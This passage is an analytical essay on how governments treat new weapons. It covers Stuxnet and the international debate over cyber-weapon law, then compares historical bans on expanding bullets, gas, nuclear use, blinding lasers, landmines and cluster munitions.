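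In 2009 the attackers introduced a second version, which changed the rotors' speed. It drove them from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute up to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up, over fifty minutes. Rotors vibrate as they pass through certain speeds and can crack each time. This version also copied itself between computers, using undisclosed flaws in Windows and stolen security certificates, which made it much easier to notice. In 2010 a little-known antivirus company in Belarus found it.

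How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than it usually lost to breakage. The officials who spoke to the New York Times dated a loss of nearly 1,000 to the weeks after Stuxnet's discovery in summer 2010. These could be separate losses, but it seems more likely that one of the dates is wrong. Langner estimated that Stuxnet delayed the Iranian programme by two years, but warned that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had other causes.

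The same officials said a programming error let the software escape from Natanz and spread to roughly 100,000 computers around the world. Langner considers that technically impossible and thinks contractors carried the software to their other customers on infected laptops.

Engineers argued about Stuxnet first, mostly over how to protect power stations and factories from imitations. The argument over whether a government should have carried out the attack began only with the 2012 article, in which Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, called it the first major cyberattack to cause physical destruction. "Somebody crossed the Rubicon," he said. D'Ascanio's questions for students include whether Stuxnet was an armed attack on Iran, whether its release distinguished military from civilian targets, and whether its developers had complied with the duty to review new weapons. No international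 court has ruled on any of these questions. Langner was more worried about proliferation, because anyone could study the code. He estimated that roughly 30 countries had offensive cyber programmes by 2013.

### Russia asks about a ban

Russia had asked for international rules long before this. *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (Lavrov, 1998) conveys a warning from Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, to the UN secretary-general about "information weapons" whose destructive effect might be comparable to that of weapons of mass destruction. Ivanov conceded that the threat was perhaps "only potential", but said governments should take preventive measures now. His draft resolution asked states whether they should prohibit the development, production or use of particularly dangerous information weapons.

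This is an almost pure example of categorical framing. It came from a major military power about seven years before the earliest known sabotage software of this type, when there was no campaign behind it and there were no known victims. The proposal soon narrowed. The text that Russia introduced in committee that October was limited to questions about legal regimes to secure networks and fight "information criminality", according to a summary by the United Nations (1998). The committee approved the item without a vote in November, according to another United Nations summary.

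The next summer, the UN's disarmament department and its research institute held a private meeting on the subject in Geneva, with participants from more than 40 countries, according to UNIDIR's *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (1999). Two months earlier, speakers at a US Naval War College conference had discussed the same question. In *Is It Time for a Treaty on Information Warfare?*, Johnson reports, and broadly agrees with, a consensus there that governments should cooperate more against computer crime but that regulating what states themselves did would be "premature".

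Their caution was a fair response to the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, since nobody knew what such weapons would do. It also suited the country that was ahead, because a country that expects to lead in a technology can gain from letting practice come before law. At about this time, American defence lawyers argued that if governments had met beforehand to decide whether foreign satellites could photograph their territory and intercept their signals, they might have adopted very restrictive rules. Instead, the first satellites looked like harmless scientific devices.

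### Whether existing law applies, and whether it is enough

Harold Koh, who had defended the legality of drone strikes in 2010, gave the American position on cyber operations in September 2012, at a conference hosted by Cyber Command. He said that established principles of international law apply in cyberspace. As with drones, the legal judgment depended on a weapon's effect rather than its type. Koh said a cyber operation that directly caused death, injury or significant destruction would probably count as a use of force, such as one that caused a meltdown at a nuclear plant or opened a dam above a town.

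He did not apply the test to Stuxnet, which the government had never acknowledged. About twenty legal experts did, in the Tallinn Manual, published in 2013. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia had invited them to work out how existing law governs cyber conflict. They agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, but split on whether it was grave enough to be an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right to defend itself by force. The manual is not legally binding. The experts also started by assuming that existing law applies, so the manual can't be evidence that existing law is enough.

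In June 2013 experts from fifteen governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the UN that international law, particularly the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information technology. Russia could accept this and still argue that existing law left gaps, and it kept asking for a treaty, although people often treat the agreement as a victory for the American side. In 2017 a successor group failed to agree on a report, partly because of disputes over self-defence and the law of war. A later UN report notes that the General Assembly adopted two separate resolutions on the subject within three weeks in December 2018. Russia sponsored one and the United States the other, and each resolution set up its own round of talks.

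Russia and the United States suspected each other's motives, with some reason. Russia was behind in the technology in 1998 and had much to gain from a ban. Its idea of information security also covered what people say. In 2011 Russia, China and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct asking governments to curb information that undermined other countries' political stability. American prosecutors have since charged Russian military intelligence officers with cutting off electricity in Ukraine by hacking. The United States was secretly running the most sophisticated operation of this kind then known while its diplomats argued that no new rules were needed.

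These motives don't decide the question. Dipert, who had no stake in the UN talks, thought a ban on cyber weapons was virtually impossible because any computer can be one and inspectors would have nothing distinctive to look for. American interests were also mixed. Owens and colleagues argued that the United States could not keep its dominance and had much to lose if cyberattacks spread, because it depended so heavily on computers.

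Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, reports that a UN working group agreed in July 2025, after four years, to create a permanent body for the talks, which he calls a first. Countries soon disputed the agenda of the new body, known as the Global Mechanism. Russia and Iran wanted it changed at the organisational session, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Earlier in 2026, several other delegations reaffirmed that existing law applies and called for more work on how it applies, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security advances work, shifts focus to implementation*. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia again stressed the need for legally binding agreements at the first substantive session, held from 20 to 24 July 2026. Global Partners Digital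 (2026) warned that reading the consensus rule as requiring unanimity could slow all of the body's work. Smaller thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December.

In 1999, the Naval War College participants called a treaty premature because little was known about cyber weapons. Opponents still call it premature, but now because states have not settled how existing law applies to these weapons.

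### A new kind of war, or no war at all

Dipert's 2010 article is the best-known philosophical case for treating cyber weapons as different from older weapons. The just war tradition, a body of thought about when war is right and how to fight it, starts from aggression, which its writers usually picture as soldiers crossing a border or weapons destroying things. A cyberattack could instead shut down banks and power grids for weeks without killing anyone or permanently breaking a machine, and the victim might not know who did it.

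He therefore wanted a theory based on harm to the functioning of the systems a nation depends on, and one that could account for doubt about the attacker's identity. He had earlier proposed a threshold for pre-emptive attacks of roughly 90 per cent likelihood and a high level of expected harm, and he suggested a similar calculation here.

Cook (2010), a philosopher at the US Air Force Academy, replied in the same journal that cyberwar was not too novel for the old principles. Barrett (2015), in *Reliable old wineskins*, likewise holds that the traditional criteria can provide all the guidance military cyber operations need. Dipert's own use of precedents gives their view some support. He thought a cyberattack was more like jamming from across a border than an invasion, and he observed that governments had long treated blockades as grounds for war even when nobody fired a shot. His examples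 show that just war writers had neglected such cases, not that their theory can't handle them.

Thomas Rid, a scholar of strategy, attacked the idea of cyberwar in "Cyber War Will Not Take Place", an article he expanded into a book in 2013. Following the Prussian theorist Clausewitz, he defined an act of war as one that is at least potentially violent, is a means of forcing an enemy to do something, and has a political purpose. He argued that no known cyberattack met all three conditions, and that the attacks people called cyberwar were forms of very old activities: espionage, sabotage (which included Stuxnet) or subversion.

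Dipert and Rid start from much the same fact, that these attacks rarely hurt anyone. Dipert concludes that the ethics of war must expand to cover them, while Rid concludes that they fall outside war. Rid's account of the record up to then seems right, and it was a useful answer to officials who kept predicting a digital Pearl Harbor. But calling Stuxnet sabotage doesn't show whether it was justified. It also moves the question from the law of war, which has public rules, to covert action, where a president may need to inform only a handful of people. This can reduce public scrutiny even if sceptics about cyberwar don't intend it.

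### Deleting a land registry

Suppose that during a war one country's hackers erase its enemy's civilian land registry, including the backups. No computer breaks and nobody is injured, but millions of people can no longer prove they own their homes.

If soldiers had burned a paper registry, they would have destroyed a civilian object, which the law of war forbids. Whether the law also protects a digital registry depends on the words "attacks" and "objects" in the 1977 protocol. The rules that protect civilian property mostly concern attacks, which the protocol defines as acts of violence, and objects. Most of the Tallinn experts thought an object had to be tangible, so data did not qualify. They would count an operation as an attack if it made a machine stop working and repairing it required new parts, so wiping a disk usually wouldn't count, though burning it out would.

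The International Committee of the Red Cross has objected that replacing paper files with digital ones should not reduce the files' protection. That is persuasive for land records, but the limits of such protection are harder to set. If all data are objects, deleting an enemy's propaganda video could count as an attack on civilian property. One solution would protect only data that civilians depend on, but governments would have to agree on a list. The approach of Owens and colleagues, which counts indirect effects, would cover the families who lost their homes. Someone would still have to decide how much disruption equals violence.

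Cases like this have already arisen outside war. In August 2012 attackers wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi state oil company. In April 2026 security researchers identified a stranger example, a sabotage program from 2005 called fast16. SecurityWeek reported that it introduced small, systematic errors into engineering calculations. It gave engineers wrong answers without deleting or breaking anything. Later analysis showed that its targets included nuclear weapons simulations, according to The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026). The program acted only when the simulated material reached a density that uranium attains inside an imploding bomb.

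Everyone in this dispute can agree that existing law applies, but they disagree about what it means. Bennett Moses lists this problem as one of four reasons a technology might need a legal response.

### Export licences and a Digital Geneva Convention

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an informal group of about forty countries that coordinates export controls, added systems related to "intrusion software" to their list. They were mainly concerned about companies that sold hacking tools to repressive governments. The control covers systems that create, deliver or direct such software, but not the software itself, because otherwise anyone with an infected laptop might need a licence to take it abroad.

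The wording still caused trouble when the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement it in 2015. Security researchers protested that they might need a licence to tell a colleague abroad about a flaw they wanted fixed. Attackers and defenders use much the same tools, as Dipert's remark about computers would suggest. The members rewrote the control in 2017 to exempt disclosing flaws and responding to incidents, and the American rules took effect only in 2022. The category survived, but it regulates sales and does not stop a government from building and using its own tools.

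In February 2017, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called on governments to adopt a Digital Geneva Convention. States would promise not to attack civilian infrastructure or technology companies in peacetime, and to report software flaws to the makers instead of stockpiling them. An independent body would investigate attacks and name those responsible. Others had already wanted a similar agreement. Wired UK's *Do we need a Geneva convention for cyber warfare?* (2010) quoted Dipert as saying that cyberwar had nothing close to the Geneva Conventions.

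Smith was linking his proposal to a treaty that almost everybody respects, although that treaty protects people in wartime and he was asking for restraint in peacetime. Microsoft also had a commercial interest, because governments were breaking into its products. His case soon grew stronger. In May 2017 criminals or spies used a leaked NSA tool for attacking Windows to disable computers in British hospitals and many other places. Governments still did not open negotiations. The proposal would have deprived them of tools they used for ordinary spying, because an agency may use the same flaw to read a rival's messages or to shut down a power station.

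### What secrecy explains

Secrecy accounts for more of the delay with cyber weapons than it did with drones. People in Marib could see the burnt-out car in 2002, and a senior American official praised the strike on television. Sanger (2012), who broke the Natanz story, says in *Obama's 'Secret Wars' Against America's Threats* that for the first couple of years the Iranians knew only that their centrifuges were failing. Fast16 stayed hidden for about 21 years. Because both operations were secret, nobody could have debated them at the time, whatever older weapons they resembled.

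Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the national debate that Owens and colleagues wanted did not follow disclosure. Specialists did respond quickly. Koh spoke three months after the New York Times article, and the Tallinn Manual appeared the next year. But in April 2016, when the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, openly told reporters that the United States was dropping "cyberbombs" on Islamic State and had never done so before, few people objected.

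Precedent may partly explain the muted response, because Work was describing a new weapon in terms of an old one, in a war where aircraft were already dropping real bombs. But the attacks also produced no photographs of the dead, and on Rosert's account of napalm, that alone would make a campaign unlikely. Dipert's further explanation was that the weapon's novelty had left a "policy vacuum". Russia still raised the subject in 1998, but the novelty gave others a reason to put it off.

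Secrecy and precedent are also harder to separate for cyber weapons than for drones. The Air Force armed the Predator in the open, and the aircraft became secret when the CIA used it. Cyber operations developed largely inside intelligence agencies, and officials who treated them as a form of espionage or covert sabotage applied the secrecy rules for those activities. In that sense the choice of precedent produced much of the secrecy. Obama still recognised that the attacks were something new, but the public learned of his view only from the 2012 article.

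## When critics had a weapon treated as a class apart

With armed drones and cyber weapons, officials mostly chose which older weapon to compare them to. In a few other cases, critics persuaded governments to treat a weapon as a class apart. Governments agreed to ban expanding bullets in 1899, blinding lasers in 1995, anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and they banned chemical weapons in stages between 1899 and 1993. Nuclear weapons also came to be treated as a separate class, though the countries that own them accept no ban. Critics of aerial bombing and submarines won rules too, but those rules collapsed in wartime.

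### The dum-dum bullet, 1899

For most of the nineteenth century, soldiers fired soft lead bullets, which flattened when they hit somebody. Then armies adopted smokeless powder, which drove bullets so hard that they needed a metal jacket, and these jacketed bullets generally kept their shape. Abbenhuis explains in *Bullets That Do Not Kill* (2026) that people called the new bullets "humanitarian" because they made smaller and cleaner wounds than the large "man-stopping" bullets they replaced.

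The British army thought its fully jacketed rifle bullets wounded too lightly. Soldiers on India's north-west frontier complained that men kept charging after several hits. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, therefore made a bullet with an exposed lead tip, which spread on impact. British forces had used expanding bullets in India and Sudan before the Hague peace conference of 1899 discussed them.

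The British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, defended the dum-dum as a projectile like any other, and he had some technical grounds. Much of the alarm came from a German surgeon's experiments on animal carcasses at Tübingen, but The Spectator reported that June that his bullet was of a totally different construction than the dum-dum's. The British surgeon Alexander Ogston added that every modern rifle bullet made terrible wounds, and that speed and weight caused most of the damage. In an 1899 piece reprinted in Armed Forces Journal's *Today in AFJ History* (2013), an American editor passed on a claim that the Russian army's latest bullet was crueller than the dum-dum.

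But Ardagh also told the conference that Britain needed the dum-dum against "savages", who he said would keep going when shot, while a European soldier would stop. This contradicted his first argument, that the dum-dum was an ordinary bullet, because an ordinary bullet would be unlikely to stop men whom other ordinary bullets had not.

Opponents of the expanding bullet likened it to the explosive bullet. In 1868 governments meeting at St Petersburg had renounced explosive projectiles weighing under 400 grams and condemned weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men". Nineteen states eventually joined, according to Watts (2015) in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*. At The Hague, delegates voted 22 to 2 against the expanding bullet, with only the United States supporting Britain.

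Coupland and Loye (2003) point out in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets* that the new rule depends on how a bullet is made. It forbids bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body" and gives examples, such as a bullet whose jacket leaves part of the core bare. An inspector can check a bullet's construction by looking at the cartridge. Britain joined on 30 August 1907, according to the UK government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907). The United States never joined. The rule bound its members only in wars among themselves, and Watts thinks this probably explains why Britain changed its mind, since its objections were mostly about colonial war.

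The dum-dum restored roughly the effect that lead bullets had always had, so in one sense it was not new. Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies, argues that a ban became possible only once jacketed bullets existed. An earlier proposal had failed because replacing soft lead with harder metal would have been "prohibitively expensive". By 1899 armies had already paid for the change, and few besides Britain's used expanding bullets, so most delegations could condemn them without harming their own countries' interests, though doing so would do some harm to the British Empire's.

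### Gas and poison

The same conference produced a declaration against projectiles whose sole object was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Such shells did not yet exist. An American delegate, the naval officer Alfred Mahan, argued that nobody could yet show them to be inhumane. He compared gas with earlier weapons, which he said people had always called barbarous at first and armies had eventually adopted anyway.

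In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price, 1995), the political scientist Richard Price asks why chemical weapons stand out among countless inventions as morally illegitimate. One possible answer is biological: people who recoiled from toxic substances may have been likelier to survive, and passed the aversion on. Price rejects this. According to *Poison Weapons Taboo*, he traces the old rule against poison to the wish of people in authority to keep "an indefensible weapon" out of struggles for power. (A cook can poison a king.)

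The rule against poison was old by 1899, whatever its source. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* finds it in a Franco-German treaty of 1675 and again in a declaration that European states signed at Brussels in 1874 but never ratified. Price argues that the inherited aversion to poison supported the ban on gas but did not make it inevitable. If delegates had waited until armies had gas shells, they might well have treated gas as they treated submarines.

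The ban did not prevent the use of gas in the First World War. In April 1915 German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders, which avoided the ban's wording on "projectiles", and both sides were soon firing gas shells. Even so, the declaration seems to have changed how people judged the use of gas. The American Legion (2013) observes that any use of gas caused controversy, even against soldiers, whereas other weapons caused revulsion only when used in particular ways, such as against civilians or the shipwrecked. It attributes this largely to the existing prohibition.

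Gas had defenders after that. History News Network's *Why Are Chemical Weapons So Bad?* recounts their argument that gas was not inherently less moral than conventional weapons, a respectable argument given the wounds that shell splinters cause. But the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned making, owning and transferring it. The Hoover Institution stresses that the 1993 treaty also created an organisation with intrusive powers of inspection.

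Watts offers a less flattering explanation, that gas had not won the war for anyone and was useful mainly for terrorising or harassing troops, so states gave up little. This probably explains why governments agreed so readily in 1925, but not why they singled out gas from the other weapons that had disappointed them. The link to poison and the earlier declaration helps explain that choice.

### "A bullet or anything else"

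The United States had used two atomic bombs before anyone could debate them in public, and for years afterwards much of its military planning treated them as larger explosives. In March 1955, during a crisis over islands held by Taiwan, President Eisenhower told reporters he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". As late as 1958, General James Gavin, who promoted small battlefield versions, predicted that they would become conventional because of their cost, effectiveness and ease of handling, according to Tannenwald's *The rise of the nuclear taboo, 1953–1960* (2009).

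In *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*, the strategist calls Eisenhower's remark "more an exhortation than a policy decision". That reading is persuasive, because Eisenhower would not have needed to tell reporters that nuclear weapons were like bullets unless people already treated them as different.

According to History News Network, President Truman came to regard nuclear weapons as "weapons of last resort". During the Korean War an American official, John Emmerson, warned in a memo that using the atomic bomb would damage the country's moral position and cause revulsion throughout Asia.

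Nina Tannenwald calls the resulting norm the nuclear taboo. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), she gives more weight to public revulsion, anti-nuclear campaigns and pressure from governments without the bomb than to self-interest. The self-interest account holds that a convention against using nuclear weapons is obviously rational because they are uniquely destructive and nobody can defend against them, but this was not obvious to Gavin. Fear of retaliation is also a weak explanation for restraint in Korea, because the Soviet Union had few bombs and China had none. Emmerson's memo fits both accounts, since he was worried about morality and about losing allies.

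Nuclear weapons are set apart by their type rather than their power, since the smallest have had about the same explosive power as the largest conventional bombs. Because of this overlap, people could again compare them with conventional weapons. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, describes how the taboo against using nuclear weapons could conflict with a harm-reduction argument, in which someone defends a small, precise nuclear strike on the grounds that it would kill fewer people than conventional fighting.

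Nuclear weapons also show that calling a weapon new can weaken restraint, because its owner can then say that the existing laws of war were not written for it. The International Court of Justice noted in 1996 that states had expressly rejected this argument. But the court could not reach a definitive conclusion about the legality of using nuclear weapons in every circumstance. A 2017 treaty bans them, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

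### Blinding lasers, 1995

Armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs well before anyone proposed a rule about them. By the 1980s it was clear that a similar device could blind soldiers. Those who saw no need for a ban compared blindness with other war wounds. In 1988 US Army lawyers concluded that a laser used against people would not cause unnecessary suffering, given what else could happen to a soldier in battle, including being lawfully killed.

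Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons at an international Red Cross conference in 1986 and got little response. Most governments knew nothing about these weapons and thought they were science fiction. Leading campaigners later dismissed autonomous weapons in the same way. The ICRC then held a series of expert meetings on blinding lasers and assembled a medical case against them. The eye focuses a laser beam onto the retina, doctors cannot repair the burn, and sudden permanent blindness does severe psychological harm. In 1992, three specialists pointed out that many countries still executed people but none still blinded them as a punishment.

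In 1994 the ICRC published a pamphlet whose title paired the gas of 1918 with the lasers of the 1990s. It evoked the image of blinded soldiers in a line, each with a hand on the shoulder of the man in front. If anything, the comparison understated the harm lasers could do, because most soldiers blinded by mustard gas recovered their sight.

Manufacturers ended the indifference in early 1995 by advertising two laser weapons that could be used against people's eyes. Watts cites a Human Rights Watch report that the US Army had at least ten laser systems in development, although he thinks their designers mainly wanted to disable optical sensors. That year the Pentagon dropped its opposition and supported a ban on intentional blinding. States adopted one on 13 October 1995 as a protocol to the CCW, and 110 had joined it by July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

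The protocol bans only laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses. Laser rangefinders and target designators, including the kind the Air Force fitted to the Predator, remain lawful, as do weapons that dazzle temporarily. The protocol also doesn't apply when a lawful laser blinds someone incidentally.

The ban on blinding lasers is the best example of a ban agreed before a weapon came into use. It took nine years from the first proposal, and governments acted only when the weapon was almost on the market. They may not have given up much, since a blinding laser offered little that a rifle didn't and the ban didn't cover the lasers armies valued most.

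### Landmines, 1997

The landmine is an old weapon. Confederate troops in the American Civil War altered artillery shells to explode underfoot, and armies laid hundreds of millions of mines during the Second World War. Soldiers thought of mines as obstacles. A 1985 US Army manual, quoted by Watts, calls them the most effective means of "reinforcing the terrain". Good practice was to mark minefields, map them and keep them under watch.

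The first modern rules reflected this comparison. The 1980 CCW protocol on mines drew largely on military doctrine, and Watts reports that it was drafted with little argument. The protocol required armies to record minefields and limited where they could lay them, on the assumption that the problem was careless use.

Campaigners in the 1990s described the same object differently. The victim sets off a mine, so at the moment it explodes nobody is deciding whether the person is a soldier or a child. It also goes on working after the war. People were still finding live Civil War mines in the American South a century later. Surgeons described the amputations, and reliable estimates put casualties at more than ten thousand a year. (Some estimates of how many mines lay in the ground were drastically too high, as Watts notes, but the casualties were real.)

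Campaigners grafted their case, to use Price's word, onto the existing rule against weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so they needed no new moral principle. In *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, Petrova (2018) makes the related argument that campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions showed that armed forces' practice fell short of the principles they professed.

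Campaigners also shifted the burden of proof from the critics of mines to the armies that used them. When a mine is treated as normal equipment, its critics must show that it does more harm than good. Once governments had seen the casualty figures, they began to ask their armies what the mines were for. In a 1996 study of how armies had actually used anti-personnel mines, the ICRC questioned their tactical value because they also injured the side that laid them and restricted its movements. Armies that wanted an exception for mines now needed evidence of their own to justify it.

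The 1997 treaty, which campaigners and friendly governments negotiated outside the CCW, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. It does not ban mines designed to be set off by vehicles. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

### Cluster munitions, 2008

Critics made the case against cluster munitions more than forty years before the ban. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) reproduces an account by the American pacifist David Dellinger, who visited North Vietnam in late 1966. He described a "mother" bomb that released 300 smaller ones, each throwing out 150 steel pellets. He wrote that they were useless against bridges but deadly against people, and that some went off later, when rescuers had arrived. Yet diplomats left cluster munitions out of the CCW in 1980.

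Defenders of cluster munitions treated them as an efficient sort of bomb and said that better fuses would deal with the duds. Borrie (2012), in *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*, attributes the eventual ban to changes in what officials assumed about the weapon's reliability, military usefulness and harm to civilians. After campaigners formed their coalition in 2003, Belgium passed a national ban and Norway tested its own stocks. The 2006 war in southern Lebanon then left fields and villages full of unexploded bomblets. Some had a self-destruct device that was supposed to fail about once in a hundred times, but clearance specialists put the real figure nearer one in ten.

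When the CCW again failed to agree on negotiations that November, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. In February 2007 they promised to prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". They didn't specify which munitions those were, so a government could sign while privately believing its own were acceptable.

The draft treaty reversed the burden of proof. It covered cluster munitions in general, and any state that wanted to keep a particular model had to argue for leaving it out of the definition. Borrie calls this method "define-and-ban". The final definition excludes only weapons that meet a set of conditions. Among other things, they must have fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition must be able to find a single target and destroy or deactivate itself if it fails. France withdrew from service an artillery shell that scattered 63 self-destructing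 bomblets over at least 10,000 square metres.

On 30 May 2008, in Dublin, 107 countries adopted the treaty. The United States stayed away, and diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks later published support the view that it raised worries about joint military operations in order to slow its allies down. In 2011 more than fifty states rejected a weaker agreement in the CCW because they thought it would undermine the ban.

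Borrie took part in the talks he describes, so he is well placed but not detached, and Norway paid for the 2009 book. His evidence is still strong on the sequence of events, because he interviewed about ninety people and could check their accounts against documents. It is weaker on whether the campaign changed governments' minds or gave them a respectable way to discard weapons they were losing interest in.

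### Balloons and submarines

In 1899 the Hague delegates also agreed not to drop explosives from balloons. Crews could not aim accurately from balloons, and the delegates limited the ban to five years because they expected better aircraft soon. Aircraft had improved by the time the declaration came up for renewal in 1907, and France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it. Britain had refused to sign in 1899 but now favoured a ban, having realised that aircraft might threaten a country that relied on its navy.

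An Italian pilot bombed targets in Libya in 1911. By the end of the First World War, all the main belligerents had bombed cities. The declaration is technically still in force, as Watts notes, but it has had no practical effect.

The effort did lead delegates in 1907 to extend an old rule against attacking undefended towns to cover attack "by whatever means", so that it applied to aircraft. When French aircraft bombed German factories in 1915, France evidently thought it had to justify the raid, and said that the factories made poison gas.

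Submarines carried much the same guns and torpedoes as surface ships, and the rules that governments drafted for them in Washington in 1922, and revived in London in 1930 and 1936, were based on this similarity. A warship, "whether surface vessel or submarine", had to stop and search a merchant vessel, and could not sink it until the crew and passengers were safe. The people who wanted restrictions were therefore the ones using incremental framing, while the navies that wanted submarines needed them to be treated as different. A submarine has no room for another ship's passengers, and it loses its main protection when it surfaces to search a ship. Obeying the rule would have made submarines nearly useless, which was largely what Britain wanted, because its surface fleet had the most to lose.

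Public opinion favoured restraint. In 1922 the American delegation received 400,000 letters and telegrams for limits and 4,000 against. But no major naval power kept to the rules on submarine warfare in the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had broken them, but did not increase his sentence for it.

### The cases side by side

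Watts identifies six traits that affect whether states will accept rules on a weapon: how effective it is, how new, how widely deployed, whether doctors can treat its wounds, how far it threatens the existing military order, and how notorious it is. The table uses a slightly different list. Its entries are judgements, and several could be argued either way.

| Weapon | Distinctive injury | Clear boundary | Military value at the time | Documented victims | Forum | Older prohibition |
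|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets | Yes, large ragged wounds | Yes, the bullet's construction | High for Britain, low for others | Some, in colonial wars | Hague conference | Explosive bullets |
| Chemical weapons | Yes, choking and burns | Mostly, but cylinders escaped in 1899 | Unknown in 1899, disappointing by 1918 | None in 1899, very many by 1925 | Hague, then Geneva | Poison |
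| Nuclear weapons | Yes, radiation | Yes in kind, no in size | Very high | Yes, in Japan | No single one | General principles only |
| Blinding lasers | Yes, permanent blindness | Yes, the designer's purpose | Low or unproven | None | CCW | Unnecessary suffering, with gas as an analogy |
| Landmines | Yes, lost limbs | Yes, a person sets it off | Moderate and disputed | Very many | Ottawa process, outside the CCW | Indiscriminate weapons |
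| Cluster munitions | Partly, through duds | Only after long negotiation | Moderate and disputed | Many | Oslo process, outside the CCW | Landmines |
| Bombs from balloons | No | Yes | Unknown in 1899, promising by 1907 | None | Hague conference | Attacks on undefended towns |
| Submarines | No | Yes | Very high | Many, at sea | Naval conferences | Rules on seizing merchant ships |

Documented victims did not determine whether a weapon was restricted. Lasers were banned without any, while the rules on submarines failed even though submarines had drowned thousands. The rules on balloons and submarines also failed despite drawing a clear boundary. The plainest difference between the rules that held and those that failed is the kind of injury involved. Balloons and submarines delivered familiar explosives and hurt people in familiar ways, so critics had no particular wound to point to. Watts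 also finds states especially unwilling to limit means of delivery, but his explanation is that a new one lets them reach enemies they could not reach before. An armed drone is likewise a means of delivery, and the missile it fires is familiar.

Military value is also consistent with most of the outcomes in the table. Nuclear weapons are harder to fit, but the states that own them have accepted a habit of not using them, without accepting a law against having them. Petrova disputes the view that only useless weapons get banned, and she is right that armies were still using landmines and cluster munitions when the bans came. However, the heaviest users mostly did not join those bans. Military value is also hard to judge independently of the outcome, because historians tend to conclude that a weapon was worth keeping if armies kept it.

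### Whether novelty mattered

The military historian Robert O'Connell, whom Watts discusses, argued that soldiers readily accept weapons that resemble older ones, as the missile resembles the catapult shot, and tend to suppress weapons with no recognisable ancestry. If so, critics should do best when they can show that a weapon is unprecedented. The record is mixed. States banned gas and blinding lasers early, when they were new, but refused to give up aircraft and submarines, which were also new. Many states also banned landmines and cluster munitions, though these had been in service for generations.

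In nearly every successful case, critics replaced one precedent with another. They likened the dum-dum to the explosive bullet, gas to poison, the laser to gas and the cluster bomb to the landmine. They had each weapon treated as a class apart from ordinary arms by grouping it with weapons that people had already condemned. Even the campaign against blinding lasers, which could credibly have claimed that the weapon was new, relied on a photograph from 1918 and a principle from 1868.

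The nuclear taboo fits this pattern least well. People feared the bomb partly because nothing like it had existed. But novelty alone did not settle whether it would be treated as a class apart. That question stayed open for years, and Gavin expected the bomb to become routine even though it was unprecedented.

Grafting is easy to find in hindsight, though, because almost any weapon resembles one that was already condemned. The people who drafted submarine rules grafted them onto a long-established law of merchant shipping, and the rules still failed. An older prohibition seems to give critics an argument that officials have trouble dismissing, but it doesn't make officials give up a weapon they think will win a war.

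### The cases nobody studies

Eight cases are too few to establish causes when there are six conditions to compare. The sample is also skewed towards bans that happened and failed attempts that at least reached a conference.

Some lesser-known failures fit the table poorly. Watts lists fuel-air explosives and flechettes, which are small metal darts, among the weapons that diplomats discussed under the CCW without agreement. Fuel-air explosives can kill by crushing the lungs with blast, which is a distinctive injury, but they have no treaty of their own. Napalm produced about the most distinctive injury of all, but states restricted it without banning it. By contrast, states agreed with hardly any dispute to ban weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, apparently because no army had much use for them.

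Scholars can also be tempted to repair a theory whenever a case doesn't fit. Watts argues that states resist rules on weapons that upset the existing order, but rulers feared poison for exactly that reason and banned it. He answers that poison disrupts politics more than battle. That may be true, but a theorist can nearly always find an answer of this kind.

Whether a ban seems to have worked also depends on when people judge it. The ban on gas looked like a failure in 1916, and the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions looked like lasting successes in 2010.

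### Leaving the treaties

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, which never joined either treaty. Ukraine could not do the same, because a withdrawal from the landmine treaty doesn't take effect while the country leaving is fighting a war. On 17 July 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending the treaty, according to the Lieber Institute's *Weapons Law*. Whether the treaty allows that is disputed.

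These departures support the view that governments give up weapons when they feel safe without them. The chance of a Russian invasion had risen, which made anything that slows infantry more valuable, though mines were no less harmful to civilians than before.

The departing governments also had to withdraw publicly, give notice and state a reason. When the Baltic and Polish defence ministers recommended withdrawal in March 2025, they cited the growing military threat and promised to keep protecting civilians. Like Ardagh in 1899, they argued that they needed the weapon, but they did not repeat his other argument, that it was like any other.

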